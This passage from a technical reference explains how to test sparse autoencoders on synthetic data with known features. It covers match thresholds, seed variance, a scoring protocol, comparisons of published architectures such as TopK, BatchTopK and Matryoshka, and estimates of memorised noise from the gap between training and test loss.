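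Uniformly random directions can be too easy to beat, because training pulls latents towards the directions in which the data vary most, and these are often close to the features. In the earlier example of twelve well-separated clusters in 256 dimensions, the best of 512 uniformly random directions has a cosine of about 0.19 with a given centre. Drawing the random directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the data gives a stricter comparison, because the best one then reaches roughly 0.55 (calculated for this reference).

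A latent can pass a chance threshold and still be wrong. In the same cluster data, a latent that copies a single sample, noise included, has a cosine of about 0.71 with the centre. That is well above chance, but half of the latent's squared length is noise. The working threshold must therefore also exclude partial matches, which is why it is set at values such as 0.8 or 0.9.

Whether the cut-off is 0.8 or 0.9 can affect the score. Korznikov and colleagues use 0.8. In their data, a feature typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, and a latent midway between the two would have a cosine of 0.82 with both (calculated for this reference). One blended latent could therefore count as recovering two features. At 0.9, this could happen only if the features had a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. One-to-one matching prevents the double count at either cut-off, but it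 would still accept the blended latent as a match for one of the features.

No threshold is right for every purpose, so the experimenter should choose one before looking at the results and also report the counts at a lower and a higher threshold. If the number of false positives changes greatly between 0.8 and 0.9, many latents are partial matches, and the histogram of best cosines will show where they lie.

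### Seeds and error bars

Training starts from random weights, so different random seeds can produce different dictionaries, and one run can't show whether a false positive is typical of the method or an accident of the seed. The experimenter should repeat training with several seeds, and repeat the whole test with newly drawn features, because one set of random directions may be easier than another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five seeds for each setting in their main comparison.

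Chanin gives a rule for judging whether two scores differ reliably. He ran each test in SAEBench, a suite of benchmarks for SAEs trained on language models, five times on the same SAE and calculated the standard deviation s of the scores. The difference between two scores from single runs has standard deviation s√2. Because five runs estimate s only roughly, the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The two scores must therefore differ by about 3.93s.

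Chanin's runs repeated only the evaluation, but the same arithmetic applies to training seeds. If MCC varies between seeds with s = 0.02, two single runs have to differ by 0.08 to be told apart. If each score is an average over five seeds, a difference of 0.035 is enough (calculated for this reference). Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and without averaging, a different variant scored best with each seed on several of the tests.

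Precision and recall also have sampling error, which depends on the number of evaluation samples. A feature that occurs three times in the evaluation set can only have a recall of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With 100 occurrences, a recall of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.03. Very rare features need either more samples or a separate line in the results.

### A scoring protocol

1. Before training, fix the list of true features, the match threshold and the number of evaluation samples. Decide whether opposite directions count as matches.
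2. Run the scoring code on an oracle that contains the true features and on a random dictionary. The first should score perfectly and the second at chance.
3. Train the SAE with at least five seeds. For each one, remove the latents that never fire on the evaluation samples and report how many there were.
4. Report MMCS or MCC together with the chance value for the same m and n.
5. Sort the live latents into matches, duplicates and false positives, and count the missed features.
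6. Plot the best cosine of every live latent, and report precision, recall and L0.
7. Give the mean and standard deviation over seeds for every number.

The oracle in step 2 can be used to check the score as well as the code. Chanin used an oracle to examine a SAEBench test called Spurious Correlation Removal, which measures how much a biased classifier improves when certain latents are switched off. The oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, so a higher score on that test did not reliably mean a better dictionary.

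The table below applies the protocol to four dictionaries of 512 latents. The values are calculated for this reference, not experimental results. The data have 12 perpendicular features in 256 dimensions, with exactly one present on each sample. The random latents fire on an unrelated 1 per cent of samples, and each duplicate fires whenever its feature is present. Uniqueness, best cosine and F1 are averages over live latents, and the match threshold is 0.9.

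| Score | 12 matches, 500 random | 12 matches, 500 duplicates | 12 matches, 500 dead | 512 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| MCC, divided by the smaller count | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Uniqueness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Mean best cosine per latent | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Mean F1 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| L0 (true value 1) | 6 | 43 | 1 | 5 |
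| Missed features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Duplicates | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| False positives | 500 | 0 | 0 | 512 |
| Dead latents | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

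## Running the test on sparse data: settings and published results

Once the data and scores are ready, the experimenter chooses the dictionary size, the sparsity of the activations, the type of SAE and the training length. In published tests on sparse data with known features, SAEs have recovered anywhere from almost all of the features to almost none. The results vary partly because of these four choices and partly because some data are harder than others.

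### The 2022 tests

The Conjecture researchers trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on their 512 features in 256 dimensions. With 512 latents, the SAEs recovered the features well at L1 coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3. Below this range, an SAE could still reconstruct the data well, but its latents matched the features poorly. Above it, too few latents were active.

Those coefficients don't carry over directly to the loss given earlier, because the 2022 code averaged the squared error over the dimensions and the penalty over the latents. In the earlier notation, λ is the published coefficient times 256, divided by the number of latents, so the good range for λ was about 0.015 to 0.15. Representing a feature with strength below λ/2 adds more penalty than it removes in squared error. At the top of the range, an SAE would therefore drop feature strengths under 0.075, which make up 7.5 per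 cent of the activations in that data. At the bottom, it would drop less than 1 per cent (calculated for this reference).

The team then enlarged the dictionary. Recovery stayed almost complete for dictionaries between 1 and 8 times the true number of features, and MMCS fell only slowly as they grew. Larger dictionaries needed larger L1 coefficients. This surprised a reader, since adding useless latents shouldn't change the penalty at which the useful ones stop lowering the total loss. The reader suspected that the code divided the loss by the number of dimensions, and one of the authors confirmed that the penalty was an average over the latents. With 4,096 latents, the published coefficient has to be eight times as large as with 512 to give the same λ. At least part of the link between dictionary size and L1 coefficient therefore comes from this averaging.

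The researchers also tried denoising autoencoders, which receive a noisy copy of each input and learn to restore the original. With the right amount of noise, these autoencoders recovered the features almost as well, but the range of noise levels that worked was narrower than the range of L1 coefficients that worked.

### Dictionary size

A test for false positives needs more latents than true features, because it examines what the surplus latents do. The main tests since 2022 had no surplus. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 latents for 3,200 features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) also compared SAEs with a correct dictionary of one latent per feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for 16,384 features in their later benchmark, SynthSAEBench. The 2022 tests therefore remain the main evidence on oversized dictionaries, but their score did not account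 for surplus latents.

The benchmark's SAE deliberately has fewer latents than the data has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this is always true of SAEs for language models. That may be right, but it is an assumption about the setting the benchmark is meant to imitate.

Having too few latents causes its own errors. Suppose an SAE has one latent for two perpendicular features that are equally strong and equally frequent. If the features never occur together, a latent along one of them gives the same squared error as a latent midway between them. If they sometimes occur together, the midway latent does better because it reconstructs the samples containing both perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this mixing hedging. A mixed latent in a small dictionary may therefore result from a lack of capacity, and is weak evidence about which false features a large dictionary would learn.

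The safest approach is to run several sizes, for example 1, 2 and 8 times the true number of features. With an L1 penalty, λ should stay the same across sizes at first, whatever averaging the code uses, and k should stay the same with TopK.

### How many latents should be active

The true L0 is known in toy data, so the experimenter can set the SAE's L0 to match it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested what happens when the SAE's L0 differs from the true one. They mostly used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that pools the activations of a batch of b samples and keeps the b × k largest. One sample can then use more latents than another, and the average L0 need not be a whole number.

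Their smallest dataset had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40 per cent of samples, for a true L0 of 2. One feature tended to fire with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature's direction, but none of one another's. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative too.

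A calculation made for this reference shows why such mixing lowers the loss. Two perpendicular features, v₀ and v₁, have strength 1 when active, and the SAE may use only one latent per sample. On three samples v₁ is active alone, and on a fourth both are active. The correct dictionary reconstructs the first three perfectly and misses one feature on the fourth, so its total squared error is 1. If the latent for v₁ is tilted 17 degrees towards v₀, the error is 0.08 on each of the first three samples and 0.45 on the fourth, for a total of 0.70. The tilted latent has a cosine of 0.96 with v₁, so it would still count as a match.

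The constant c is zero in this example. An SAE that learns c can use it to account for the average contribution of a feature it leaves out, so a tilt helps only if the features fire together more or less often than they would by chance. This is probably why the uncorrelated features in the experiment didn't mix.

The larger dataset had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and probabilities falling from 0.345 to 0.05. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give its true L0 as 11, although the stated probabilities add up to about 9.9. They trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18:

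- At 11, the SAE learned the true features.
- At 5, every latent was a mixture, and those for the most frequent features were especially bad.
- At 18, many latents were correct, but others mixed several features.

They then compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0. On 100,000 samples, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the correct dictionary 4.88. At an L0 of 1 or 2, trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary, although their latents barely resembled the features. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0. On such a plot, a new design that found exactly the right features would score worse than existing ones wherever L0 was too low.

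The correlations that these mixed latents exploit belong to the distribution, so any that fall below the match threshold are distribution-level false positives.

An L0 that is too high is a problem for a different reason. The correct dictionary can already reconstruct noiseless data perfectly, so changing it cannot lower the loss. But with extra latents allowed on each sample, other dictionaries can reconstruct the data equally well, so minimising the loss doesn't necessarily produce the correct one.

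With an L1 penalty or a JumpReLU, the experimenter controls L0 only through a coefficient. (A JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.) Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU SAEs settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of coefficients. In *SynthSAEBench* they used a controller that automatically raises the coefficient when too many latents are active and lowers it when too few are.

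The 2025 study also proposes a way to find the right L0 without knowing the features. The method projects a batch of inputs onto every latent direction, sorts the results, and takes the n-th largest projection per sample, with n well above any plausible L0. If a latent represents a single feature, its projection is near zero when that feature is absent, whereas a latent that mixes features still picks up its other components. In the 50-feature data, both this value and the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents were lowest at an L0 of 11. On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the method pointed to an L0 of about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100. They consider the method imperfect because the curve was nearly flat at high L0 on some layers.

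### TopK against its rivals

Korznikov and colleagues gave every SAE the correct settings for data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the input several times, first with a small initial group of its latents and then with progressively larger groups, which encourages it to put the most general features first.

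When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, counting a cosine above 0.8 as recovery. The other three explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. Although its dictionary had exactly the right size and sparsity, nearly all its latents were false positives, unless most were dead or duplicates of the ones that matched.

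The researchers attribute TopK's success to its hard limit, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. The explanation is plausible, but it is odd that a fixed limit helps when the number of active features varies from sample to sample. Only about 9 per cent of samples contain exactly 20 (calculated for this reference). BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can follow that variation. An experimenter could test the explanation by starting with BatchTopK on a pool of one sample, which is the same as TopK, and enlarging the pool step by step to see where recovery fails.

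When features occurred with unequal frequencies, all four architectures had an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, so explained variance did not show how many features a dictionary had found. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka found a few more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most frequent ones.

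These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent ones, the 43 per cent that TopK found would account for nearly 99 per cent of all activations, and the 7 to 9 per cent that the other three found would account for 50 to 59 per cent (calculated for this reference). In that case, TopK would have missed mainly features that occur less than about once in 1,000 samples, while the other three would have missed features responsible for almost half of all activations.

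Korznikov and colleagues also trained the same four architectures on SynthSAEBench data, which include correlations and parent-child features, and TopK came first again. They call TopK's advantage an artefact of their simplified data because it didn't carry over to their tests on a language model, but this result makes that less certain. The SynthSAEBench data have 34 active features on average. With 20 active latents, which is too few, TopK's MMCS was 0.64, compared with 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. With 100, which is too many, all four scored higher, and TopK reached 0.825.

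### SynthSAEBench

The standard dataset in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which each parent has four mutually exclusive children. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures, which did not include plain TopK. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, and they used L0 values from 15 to 45 with five seeds per setting.

| Architecture | Reconstruction | Match with true features |
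|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88 |
| BatchTopK | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| JumpReLU | Intermediate | Close to BatchTopK |
| Matching Pursuit | Best | Poor MCC and F1 |

The fifth architecture, a standard L1 SAE, did poorly on every measure in a version of the data with deeper family trees. But it had the best MCC of all when the researchers made feature strengths vary much more widely, and they couldn't explain why.

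For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression classifier on the true labels for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The classifiers had an average F1 of 0.974. A linear readout can therefore detect these features very accurately, so the SAEs' lower scores aren't due to missing information in the activations. The F1 of 0.88 leaves out the thousands of features that have no latent.

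L0 affected both the number and the kind of errors. At a higher L0, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but fired more often when those features were absent. An experimenter who reports results at only one L0 could therefore make the same architecture look prone to misses or to false positives, depending on the L0 chosen.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs but the lowest MMCS in those of Korznikov and colleagues. The scores are not directly comparable. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, each latent would have to represent four features on average, and a direction midway between four perpendicular features has a cosine of only 0.5 with each. A dictionary of that size therefore cannot reach an MMCS of 0.825 over all the features (calculated for this reference), so Korznikov and colleagues must have used a larger dictionary or averaged over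 something else. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed how Matryoshka SAEs revive dead latents, which improved the SAEs' scores. A reliable ranking of architectures would require comparing them with the same dictionary size, L0 and score.

### Better reconstruction without better features

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor feature recovery. An ordinary SAE computes all its activations in one pass. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time:

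1. Find the latent whose direction has the largest projection onto the input.
2. Subtract that projection from the input, which leaves a remainder.
3. Find the latent with the largest projection onto the remainder, subtract again, and repeat until k steps are complete.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit SAEs while their MCC and F1 fell; for the other architectures, explained variance fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit the overlap between features to improve reconstruction without learning the features themselves.

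A likely reason is that 4,096 latents cover the possible directions more densely in 256 dimensions than in 1,536. Some latent will probably point roughly along whatever remainder is left after a few steps, even if that latent doesn't represent an active feature. A later section calculates how well a dictionary can reconstruct pure noise in this way.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting, but it differs from memorising samples. Their standard runs used 200 million samples, about 60 per decoder weight (calculated for this reference), which left little opportunity to memorise individual ones. The improvement should therefore hold on new samples too.

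The method for reviving dead latents can also affect the number of false positives. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs often use an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. This helps when the dictionary is too small, but in an oversized dictionary on noisy data, it may train latents that would otherwise stay dead to fit noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that their L1 SAEs had no problem with dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss, provided the penalty was increased gradually at the start of training. A test for false positives should therefore compare runs with and without the auxiliary loss.

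### Training length

None of these studies measured how recovery on toy data changes with training length. *Sparse but Wrong* used 15 million samples for its toy models, and SynthSAEBench used 200 million. Korznikov and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used or how long they trained their synthetic SAEs, so slow convergence could explain part of the failure they report.

A loss that has stopped falling doesn't prove that an SAE has converged. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE on language-model activations, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most latent directions were still close to their random starting values at the 5 per cent mark. The Conjecture researchers had suspected the same of their own language-model runs. On toy data, the experimenter can check for convergence by recording MMCS at regular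 intervals and stopping training only when it levels off.

The training run needs enough samples for the rarest features to occur many times. The rarest feature in the unequal-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues would occur about 50 times in 15 million samples and 600 times in 200 million. The lowest initial probability in SynthSAEBench is 0.0005, which gives 100,000 occurrences in 200 million samples (calculated for this reference). Missing a feature that occurred 100,000 times is stronger evidence of a weakness in the method than missing one that occurred 50 times.

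An SAE that starts training with too low an L0 may not recover after the L0 is corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature data with an L0 that moved gradually to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and stayed there for the last 5,000. When the L0 started at 20, the SAE still learned the correct features. When it started at 2, many latents were still wrong at the end. The researchers suspect that a low L0 leads to solutions that are hard to leave with further training, although 5,000 steps may also have been too few. If L0 has to change during training, it is safer to start high and lower it.

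### What the theorems guarantee

Experiments alone can't show whether a failure occurs because the loss favours the wrong dictionary or because training doesn't reach the best one. Theoretical results address these possibilities separately.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the reconstruction loss of an SAE with no thresholds and no L1 penalty, whose encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. If features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in small models of superposition, the true directions minimise this loss. But even with these directions, the SAE's activations can be wrong.

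In one of their examples, two features point in opposite directions along one axis, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The input contains only the difference, 0.2, so the SAE assigns 0.2 to the first feature and 0 to the second. In another example, three features 120 degrees apart have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE assigns 0.3 to the first and 0 to the others. MMCS would be perfect in both cases, because every learned direction is correct.

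Cui and colleagues count a feature as fully recovered only if its activations are also correct. They prove that full recovery happens in the limit where each feature is almost always absent, provided no two feature directions have a positive dot product. In that limit, almost every non-empty sample contains a single feature, so no other feature interferes with it. When the number of latents equals the number of features, this solution is also the only one that minimises the loss, apart from the order of the latents.

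The toy datasets are far from this limit. In data with 5 active features on average, about 4 per cent of samples contain at most one active feature. In the equal-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues, about one sample in 24 million does (calculated for this reference), yet TopK found 99.9 per cent of the directions. An SAE can therefore recover nearly all the directions without the extreme sparsity that guarantees full recovery.

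Chen and colleagues adjust the threshold of each latent during training so that latents fire rarely but do not die. They prove that this method recovers every feature when the data is made of sparse, non-negative combinations of features that meet their conditions. They describe it as the first SAE training algorithm with such a guarantee. The proof doesn't extend to training with L1 penalties, TopK or BatchTopK, or to data outside the assumed model, such as clusters or a cube.

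### Why later results were worse than those of 2022

As calculated earlier, the 2022 data had less interference. Suppose an SAE already has all the correct directions, measures each input along them, and keeps as many latents as there are active features. In the 2022 data, about 4 of the 5 latents it keeps would match active features. In the equal-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues, only about 7 of 20 would, because roughly 13 of the 3,180 absent features give stronger readings than the active ones they displace (estimated for this reference). A correct dictionary then has less of an advantage in reconstruction, so training pushes the SAE toward it less strongly, although TopK's success shows that some advantage remains.

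The table compares the datasets. Interference (calculated for this reference) is the typical stray signal along an absent feature's direction, divided by the average strength of an active feature.

| Data | Active features | Interference | Latents per true feature | Best reported recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 features, 256 dimensions (2022) | 5 | 0.16 | 1 to 8 | Almost complete, with an L1 penalty |
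| 50 perpendicular features, 100 dimensions | 11 | 0 | 1 | Complete, with BatchTopK at the right L0 |
| 3,200 equally frequent features, 100 dimensions | 20 | 0.46 | 1 | 99.9 per cent with TopK, almost none with three others |
| 16,384 features, 768 dimensions | 34 | 0.21 | 0.25 | Mean F1 of 0.88, with Matryoshka |

Interference can't be the whole explanation, because it is only slightly higher in SynthSAEBench than in the 2022 data. SynthSAEBench also has correlated features, parent-child features and too few latents, all of which reward latents that mix features. The 2022 features fired independently, and there was at least one latent for each. The *Sparse but Wrong* data had no interference, yet a low L0 was enough to spoil every latent.

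The choice of settings also favoured the 2022 result. The Conjecture researchers tried many L1 coefficients and used the true features to see which worked. Their range of 0.03 to 0.3 therefore describes what an SAE can do when someone who knows the true features tunes it. Korznikov and colleagues used the true dictionary size and L0, but did not report a similar search over other settings.

The two studies used different SAE architectures as well as different data. Korznikov and colleagues did not train an L1 SAE on their synthetic data, so it is unclear whether the 2022 method would have failed there too. Training L1, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on both datasets would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. Adding runs with 2 and 8 latents per feature would show what surplus latents learn.

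## Comparing training and test loss to find memorised noise

An SAE with sample-specific false positives reconstructs its training samples better than new samples from the same source. The numbers of latents and samples roughly predict the size of this difference.

### How a latent stores a sample

*The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein, 2010) describes the extreme case, in which the dictionary can be as large as the training set. An obvious algorithm is then to represent each sample by itself, but this is likely to perform poorly on unseen signals. The TopK SAE in the background section, which stored 1,000 noise points, was an example.

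An SAE with ReLUs and thresholds can memorise noise too (the figures here are calculated for this reference). Suppose the training set is 1,000 samples of Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of 256 dimensions, so each sample has length about 16. Each sample gets its own latent, whose encoder and decoder both point along the sample. A sample's projection onto its own latent's direction is about 16, while its projections onto the other 999 directions rarely exceed 5. If every latent doubles the projection, subtracts 16 and applies a ReLU, its activation is about 2 × 16 − 16 = 16 on its own sample and zero on the others. The SAE then reconstructs the whole training set with one active latent per sample. On a new noise sample, every projection is well below the 8 needed to activate a latent, so the SAE outputs zero and explains none of the variance.

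An L1 penalty does not discourage latents from memorising individual samples. The decoder directions have length one, so by the triangle inequality, the activations that reconstruct a sample exactly must add up to at least the sample's length. A single latent that points at the sample achieves this minimum. With c = 0, no dictionary can have a lower training loss than one with such a latent for every training sample, whatever the value of λ. A commenter in the online discussion *Paper superposition memorization and double descent* writes that a feature for a single data point is, by definition, the sparsest feature possible.

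### Evidence that small networks memorise

A network that could store its training samples won't necessarily learn to do so. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a close relative of the SAE, a denoising autoencoder with one ReLU layer. It has no thresholds or sparsity penalty, but it does have weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. They assume that there are at least as many hidden units as training samples, and that the samples all point more than 90 degrees away from one another. Under these assumptions, they prove that the training loss has a local minimum where each unit in use holds a scaled copy of one sample and the other units have zero weights. Each training sample activates almost nothing except its own unit.

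At most n + 1 directions in n dimensions can all be more than 90 degrees apart, so the proof covers only small datasets. In the experiments, an encoder trained on five photographs of faces had columns that were copies of the photographs, while one trained on 10,000 had columns that captured general statistics of the data. Zhang and colleagues also prove that one network can do both, storing samples that are repeated many times in the dataset and learning general directions for the well-sampled clusters.

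Researchers have detected memorised images in image generators by checking whether activity is concentrated on a few units. This would not work for an SAE, because its training concentrates activity on a few latents whether or not those latents have memorised anything.

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic trained the small networks from *Toy Models of Superposition* on limited datasets. They found that the networks stored data points in superposition when trained on little data, and features when trained on more. Between these two regimes they saw double descent, in which the test loss rises and then falls again as the dataset grows. *More findings on memorization and double descent* replicated some of these results. None of these networks was an SAE, but the results are a reason to test SAEs at several sample sizes. An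 experimenter who tested only two might pick sizes between which the test loss rises, and conclude that more data does harm.

### When each latent averages several samples

Complete memorisation takes one latent per sample. With fewer latents, several samples have to share one, which captures only part of their noise. A short calculation made for this reference gives the size of this effect.

Suppose r training samples share a latent, and each sample is the same centre μ plus independent noise with total variance V = nσ². If μ is long compared with the noise, the latent's activation hardly varies, so its best reconstruction is the mean of the r samples. This mean is μ plus the average of r noise vectors, which has total variance V/r.

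On a new sample, the sample's own noise and the noise left in the mean are independent, so their variances add up:

test error = V + V/r = V(1 + 1/r)

On a training sample they are not independent, because the mean already contains 1/r of that sample's noise. The error consists of the remaining 1 − 1/r of the sample's own noise and 1/r of the noise of each of the r − 1 others:

training error = V[(1 − 1/r)² + (r − 1)/r²] = V(1 − 1/r)

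The test error exceeds the training error by 2V/r. With r = 1, the training error is zero and the test error is 2V, because the stored noise adds to the noise of the new sample.

The number of latents active at once does not affect the errors or the gap, as long as the activations are given. If k latents fire on each sample, each latent has k times as many samples to average, but every reconstruction contains the leftover noise of k latents, and the two factors cancel. So r can stand for the number of training samples divided by the number of live latents. The table gives the errors and the gap as percentages of the noise variance V.

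| Live latents | Training samples | Samples per latent | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5,120 | 427 | 99.8 | 100.2 | 0.5 |
| 512 | 5,120 | 10 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| 512 | 512,000 | 1,000 | 99.9 | 100.1 | 0.2 |
| 102,400 | 15,000,000 | 146 | 99.3 | 100.7 | 1.4 |

The first two rows could describe the twelve Gaussian clusters. The gap between training and test loss is hard to see with twelve latents and obvious with 512, about 43 for each cluster.

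The last row is the largest dictionary in the 2022 language-model run. Nobody knows how much of a language model's activations is noise, but if noise made up a tenth of the variance, the gap would be only about 0.14 per cent of the total. On this estimate, a test loss would have been close to the training loss that the Conjecture researchers reported, and memorised noise would explain little of the mismatch with their toy data. But the estimate is probably too low.

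An SAE with no spare latents can also overfit heavily and still find the right directions. In the cluster data described earlier, where the centres are 16 units from the origin and σ = 1, a latent that averages five samples has a cosine of 0.91 with the centre and passes a threshold of 0.9. At five samples per latent, the gap between training and test loss is 40 per cent of the noise variance.

### Why the real gap can be larger

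The calculation treats the set of samples that activate each latent as fixed, but training also adjusts these sets to lower the loss. For example, suppose a single direction, whose activations may be positive or negative, is fitted to twenty samples of pure noise in 256 dimensions. If the activations are fixed in advance, the best direction removes 1/20 of the noise, or 5 per cent. If they can adapt to the samples, the best direction removes about 8 per cent, but only 0.4 per cent on new samples (calculated for this reference). So 2V/r is better read as a lower estimate of the gap than as a forecast.

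Latents also differ in how often they fire. A latent that fires on a share p of N samples averages over pN samples, which leaves noise of V/(pN). This noise affects only that share of samples, so it adds V/N to the average test error, whatever p is. The total gap therefore depends on how many latents are live and does not show which of them have memorised most. In the 2022 run, a latent that fired once in a million inputs would have had 15 training samples. The gap would be 13 per cent of the noise variance on the inputs that activate it, but it would barely change the average loss.

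In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained L1 SAEs on a layer of a one-layer language model. Many latents fired on only about one input in ten million, although the researchers had expected latents to be either meaningful or dead. The training set had 8 billion samples, so each of these latents fired on about 800 of them. Averaging over that many samples would alone leave little memorised noise, so rare firing by itself is poor evidence of memorisation.

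Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work, reported in a comment published with it that more than half of his latents were in a group that activated extremely rarely. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, which also appeared with other random seeds. He took this as evidence that the direction reflected something about the model rather than an artefact of the autoencoder. If the seeds shared their training samples, however, the direction could have come from a quirk of those samples, so repeating the run on different text would be more convincing.

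Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resetting their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Each reset latent starts out tuned to a single sample. Training on billions of samples can move it towards a recurring pattern, but repeated training on a small dataset may leave it tuned to that sample. A test for memorisation should therefore include runs without these resets.

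### What sample-complexity theorems add

Some mathematical results on how many samples dictionary learning needs bound the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on new data. Vainsencher and colleagues prove such a bound for all dictionaries of a given size at once. In the notation used here, for inputs of length one, the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most order √(nm log N / N), where N is the number of samples.

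The guarantee is weak in practice. With 512 latents in 256 dimensions, and activations that add up to no more than 10 on any input, keeping the excess below 0.1 takes about 84 million samples, or 164,000 per latent. With 512,000 samples the bound is above 1.1, which is no help because an SAE that outputs zero already has an error of 1 (calculated for this reference). The averaging estimate for the same case was a gap of 0.2 per cent of the noise variance. The two differ so much because the bound has to hold for the worst dictionary and the worst distribution. Vainsencher and colleagues also prove a version in which the training error is multiplied by a constant above 1 and the excess shrinks in proportion to nm log N / N, without the square root. The averaging estimate shrinks at the same rate, apart from the logarithm.

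*Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013) shows that a gap of order √(log N / N) applies to a family of methods that includes principal component analysis and K-means clustering. The result covers every allowed dictionary, not only the best one, which matters because SAE training may stop well short of the best. *Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding* (2025) adds a bound for codes with hard limits on both sparsity and rank, and this bound also shrinks as the sample grows. The 2010 and 2013 bounds assume the best possible activations for each input, but an SAE computes its activations with an encoder, whose weights can also overfit.

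Other research has studied how many samples are needed to find the true directions. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) analyse a squared error with an L1 penalty, on data made of sparse combinations of G directions plus noise. They prove that, with high probability, the training loss has a local minimum close to the true dictionary. Without noise, on the order of nG³ samples are enough, which for the 2022 toy data is 34 billion, up to an unknown constant. One of the earlier results they list, for noiseless data with a special kind of coefficient, needs only on the order of G log(nG) samples, or about 6,000. (Both numbers were calculated for this reference.) The two numbers are so far apart that the theorems don't settle how many samples are needed in practice.

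When the data are noisy, the number of samples needed grows as the inverse square of the acceptable distance between the learned and true dictionaries. Averaging follows the same rule. If each sample has noise variance V, the average of r samples has noise variance V/r, so halving the typical distance takes four times as many samples.

The theorem's conditions exclude most of the toy data in use. For k active features, the absolute cosines between any feature and any k others must add up to at most 1/4. In the 2022 data, a typical feature's five largest absolute cosines add up to about 0.9 (calculated for this reference). The signs of the active features must also be uncorrelated, which fails if all strengths are positive. The guarantee still holds with a limited number of outliers, meaning samples unrelated to the dictionary. But it covers only a dictionary with exactly as many directions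 as the data, so it does not apply to surplus latents.

### Running the comparison

1. Draw N training samples and keep them fixed. Draw a separate test set from the same generator, with the same feature directions but new switches, strengths and noise.
2. Train SAEs of several sizes, for example with 1, 2 and 8 latents per true feature, on sets with about 10, 100 and 1,000 samples per latent. Give all of them the same number of update steps, so that a small dataset means more repetition and not less training.
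3. After training, measure the squared error, the sum of the activations and L0 on both sets, using the final weights for both.
4. Plot each of these against the number of latents and against N.

Language-model activations should be split into training and test sets by document. Tokens from the same document share a subject and often whole phrases, so splitting by token would put near copies of training samples in the test set, and a latent that had memorised training samples would appear to work on new data. Duplicate documents cause the same problem and should be removed before the split.

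If the training error falls as the dictionary grows while the test error rises, the extra latents have memorised noise. If both fall, the extra latents have captured something that recurs in the data, which may or may not be a true feature. If neither changes, the extra latents are probably dead or duplicates.

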